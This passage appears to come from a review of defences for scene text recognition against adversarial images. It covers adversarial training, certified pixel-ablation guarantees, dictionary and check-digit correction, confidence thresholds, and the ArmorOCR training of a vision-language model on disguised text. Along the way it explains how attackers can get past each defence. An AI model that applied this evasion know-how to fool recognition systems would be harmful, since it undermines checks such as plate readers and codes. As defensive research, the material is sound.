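Adversarial training alters each training image with a short gradient attack that raises the loss of the correct word, then updates the recogniser to read the altered image correctly. It uses the same sequence loss as ordinary training, so it works with CTC and attention decoders. With seven attack steps per image, training takes about eight times as much computation.

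*Accurate and Robust Scene Text Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) applies this method to word recognition rather than image classification. Across seven collections of photographs, it reports better resistance to attacks and higher accuracy on ordinary images, especially low-resolution ones. The higher accuracy is notable because adversarial training often makes classifiers less accurate on clean images. The paper suggests treating adversarial training as a way to add varied training data. Its abstract doesn't give the size of the gains or name the attacks used for testing.

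Adversarial training adds no separate filter for an attacker to get around, so a fresh white-box attack on the trained recogniser is already adaptive. The result then depends on whether the attacker makes the kind of change used in training. For example, training on changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel does not cover attacks that turn a black pixel white.

*Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) shows how badly adversarial training can fail. CAPTCHAs are distorted texts that websites use to keep out programs, so here the website is the attacker and the program that reads the text is the defender. The paper trained five image-classification networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, with changes of up to 16 grey levels and about 6 on average. It then tested them on CAPTCHAs that also had false foreground shapes and shifted colour channels. ResNet50's recognition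 rate fell from 96.18% in training to 3.96% on these CAPTCHAs, and VGG19's fell from 89.82% to 2.21%. Overfitting may explain some of each drop, because the first figure is for training images and the second is for new ones, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The defender could train on few-pixel attacks instead, but finding them is slow. The one-pixel search that needs the fewest queries runs the recogniser 12,400 times per image, so one pass through the 14.4 million synthetic images used to train the five older recognisers would take about 180 billion runs. The review calls adversarial training the most effective known defence against white-box attacks, but lists the time it takes and its weakness against unfamiliar attacks as its main limitations.

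### Guarantees for a fixed number of pixels

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's output. The proof therefore also covers adaptive attacks that stay within that limit.

Random ablation can give image classifiers a guarantee against few-pixel attacks. The system classifies the image many times, each time hiding all but k randomly chosen pixels, and returns the most frequent answer. A changed pixel can affect only the runs in which it is visible.

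If an attacker changes seven pixels in a 3,200-pixel crop, and each run shows 100 pixels chosen at random, the chance that a run shows none of the changed pixels is about (1 − 100/3,200)⁷ = 0.80. The attacker can therefore affect at most 20% of the runs. If the original answer wins more than 70% of the runs on the clean image, it still wins with more than 50% after any seven-pixel attack.

Reading a word from 100 pixels, about 3% of the crop, is difficult. Showing more pixels makes reading easier but weakens the guarantee. With more than about 300 visible pixels, an attacker who changes seven pixels can affect more than half of the runs, which makes the guarantee impossible. With 1,000 visible pixels, the same attacker can affect 93% of the runs.

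The problem is worse for words, because the votes are split among many strings. If each of eight letters is correct in 95% of the runs, independently of the others, the whole word is correct in only 66%, which is below the 70% needed. Voting on each letter separately would easily pass that threshold, but when a run misses a letter, all the later ones shift and their votes count towards the wrong positions.

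The review covers no certified defences for text recognition. The calculation suggests that adapting this certified method from image classification would take more than replacing the classifier with a recogniser. The method would also offer no guarantee against a dense attack, which can change all 3,200 pixels.

### Correcting the text

A corrector looks for the word w that best explains the recogniser's output, usually by maximising

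p(w) × p(output | w)

where p(w) reflects how common the word is and p(output | w) how likely the recogniser is to misread w in this way. The corrector never sees the pixels, so it makes no difference to this step whether the attack was dense or changed only a few of them.

Suppose a sign reads "quay" and an attack makes the recogniser output "quiy". Both "quay" and "quit" are one letter substitution from "quiy". If a spelling corrector assigns the two misreadings equal probability, but "quit" is twenty times as common as "quay", it will output "quit". This makes the error harder to notice, because "quit" is an ordinary English word and "quiy" is not. Correction can also spoil a correct reading, for instance by changing the brand name "Flickr" to "flicker".

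An attacker can get past dictionary correction by changing every character, as Li and colleagues do, or by making the recogniser output a word that is in the dictionary. Balkanski and colleagues required their attack on Tesseract to produce an English word, which is close to an adaptive test of dictionary correction, but they did not run a corrector.

Spell-checking doesn't work on number plates, codes and prices because they have no spelling to check. In one of Chen and Xu's examples, a system read the driving licence number NHL12506717 as NAL12505717. Both have the same pattern of letters and digits, so nothing in the output reveals the two errors.

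Some codes include a check digit, which helps more than a dictionary. Suppose the last digit of a code is the final digit of the sum of the others, as in 24501, where 2 + 4 + 5 + 0 = 11. If an attack changes the 4 to a 9, the sum becomes 16 and the check fails. The failure shows that there is an error, but not which digit is wrong. An attacker who knows the rule can also change the 5 to a 0, which gives 29001. The first four digits again add up to 11, so the code passes.

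A database can provide a stronger check. A car park that expects 200 registered vehicles can reject any other plate, so an attacker would have to make the recogniser output one of the registered plates. Such a strict check is rarely possible when the text is a price.

The review also lists detecting tampered text as a defence. One method it describes treats each block of text in a document as a node in a graph, links nearby blocks, and looks for any that don't match their surroundings. This can reveal text pasted in from elsewhere, but a single cropped word has no other blocks to compare it with.

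### Rejecting uncertain words

A system can refuse to output any word whose confidence is below a threshold, and pass the image to a person. This catches attacks that stop as soon as a character changes. In the "coat" example, the attack left the blank at 0.48 and "a" at 0.47, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject "cot". It would also reject the unaltered image, because "a" started at only 0.50.

An attacker who knows the confidence threshold can keep altering the image until the wrong word passes it. Suppose one position decides the word and has only two likely labels. A confidence of 0.9 then corresponds to a logit margin of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If a correct reading is just above a 0.9 threshold, the attacker must move the margin from 2.2 to −2.2, a change of 4.4, which is twice the change needed without the threshold. If the margin starts at 5, the attacker must change it by 7.2 instead of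 5, or 44% more.

If the effect on the margin grows in proportion to the perturbation, the rejection threshold at most doubles the perturbation size an attack needs on an image that the system would have accepted unaltered. For CRNN, doubling Xu and colleagues' average size of 0.89 for untargeted attacks on IIIT5K-Words would mean about four grey levels per pixel, which is still a small change. An attacker limited to seven pixels has less room to enlarge the perturbation, so rejection may be more useful against few-pixel attacks. In either case, the threshold works as intended only if the recogniser's confidence is calibrated.

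### Training on disguised text

Some recent work uses "adversarial" for text that people can read but models can't, even though nobody has optimised the pixels. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces both a test set of such images, called AdvSpot, and a training method for vision-language models. The text may be rotated, mirrored, tiny, covered by a pattern, drawn with dots or symbols, or blended into an AI-generated picture.

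The changes in AdvSpot are large and visible, and they don't depend on any particular model's gradients or outputs. AdvSpot also has no unaltered originals for comparison, so it measures how well a model reads difficult text rather than how easily an attacker can change what the model reads.

AdvSpot contains 383 images of 13 types, chosen from tens of thousands of real-world candidates. Two annotators separately marked the text in each image, and Cao and colleagues kept only the regions on which the two annotators agreed. The model answers a question about one piece of text, and its answer counts as correct if it contains the expected string.

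ArmorOCR trains Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, in two stages. In the first, a student copy of the model receives the original image, while a teacher copy receives the correct text and a version of the image made easier to read, for example by rotating or shrinking it. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. After training, the model needs only the original image. In the second stage, the model generates eight responses to each prompt and receives rewards for finding the text, transcribing it and answering questions. The first stage uses 50,000 synthetic examples and the second uses 70,000.

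The table gives accuracy in per cent on AdvSpot as a whole and on eight of the 13 types. The last column shows the best of seven other models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Type of text | Before training | ArmorOCR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Made of symbols | 0.0 | 68.6 | 31.4 |
| Made of lines | 2.9 | 54.3 | 14.3 |
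| Covered by a pattern | 26.7 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| Mirrored | 20.0 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Rotated | 48.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Low contrast | 45.7 | 42.9 | 74.3 |
| Stylised letters | 30.0 | 26.7 | 70.0 |
| All 13 types | 29.8 | 57.1 | 45.2 |

The two decreases are tiny. The percentages fit 30 or 35 images per type, so each drop would be a single image. The gains are much larger for some disguises than for others, perhaps because a program can easily generate training examples of the disguises with larger gains. Results on another test set, AdvOCR, are consistent with this explanation, since accuracy rose from 12% to 68% on synthetic images but only from 30% to 44% on real ones. After the first stage, accuracy on AdvSpot was 46.8% when the teacher was given the easier, transformed image, compared with 34.7% when it was given only the original image and the correct text. On three general text-reading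 benchmarks, ArmorOCR performed about as well as the model it started from.

All of these tests use fixed collections of images. None includes a search for changes that would fool ArmorOCR in particular, whether by adjusting every pixel slightly, flipping a few pixels or designing a new disguise.
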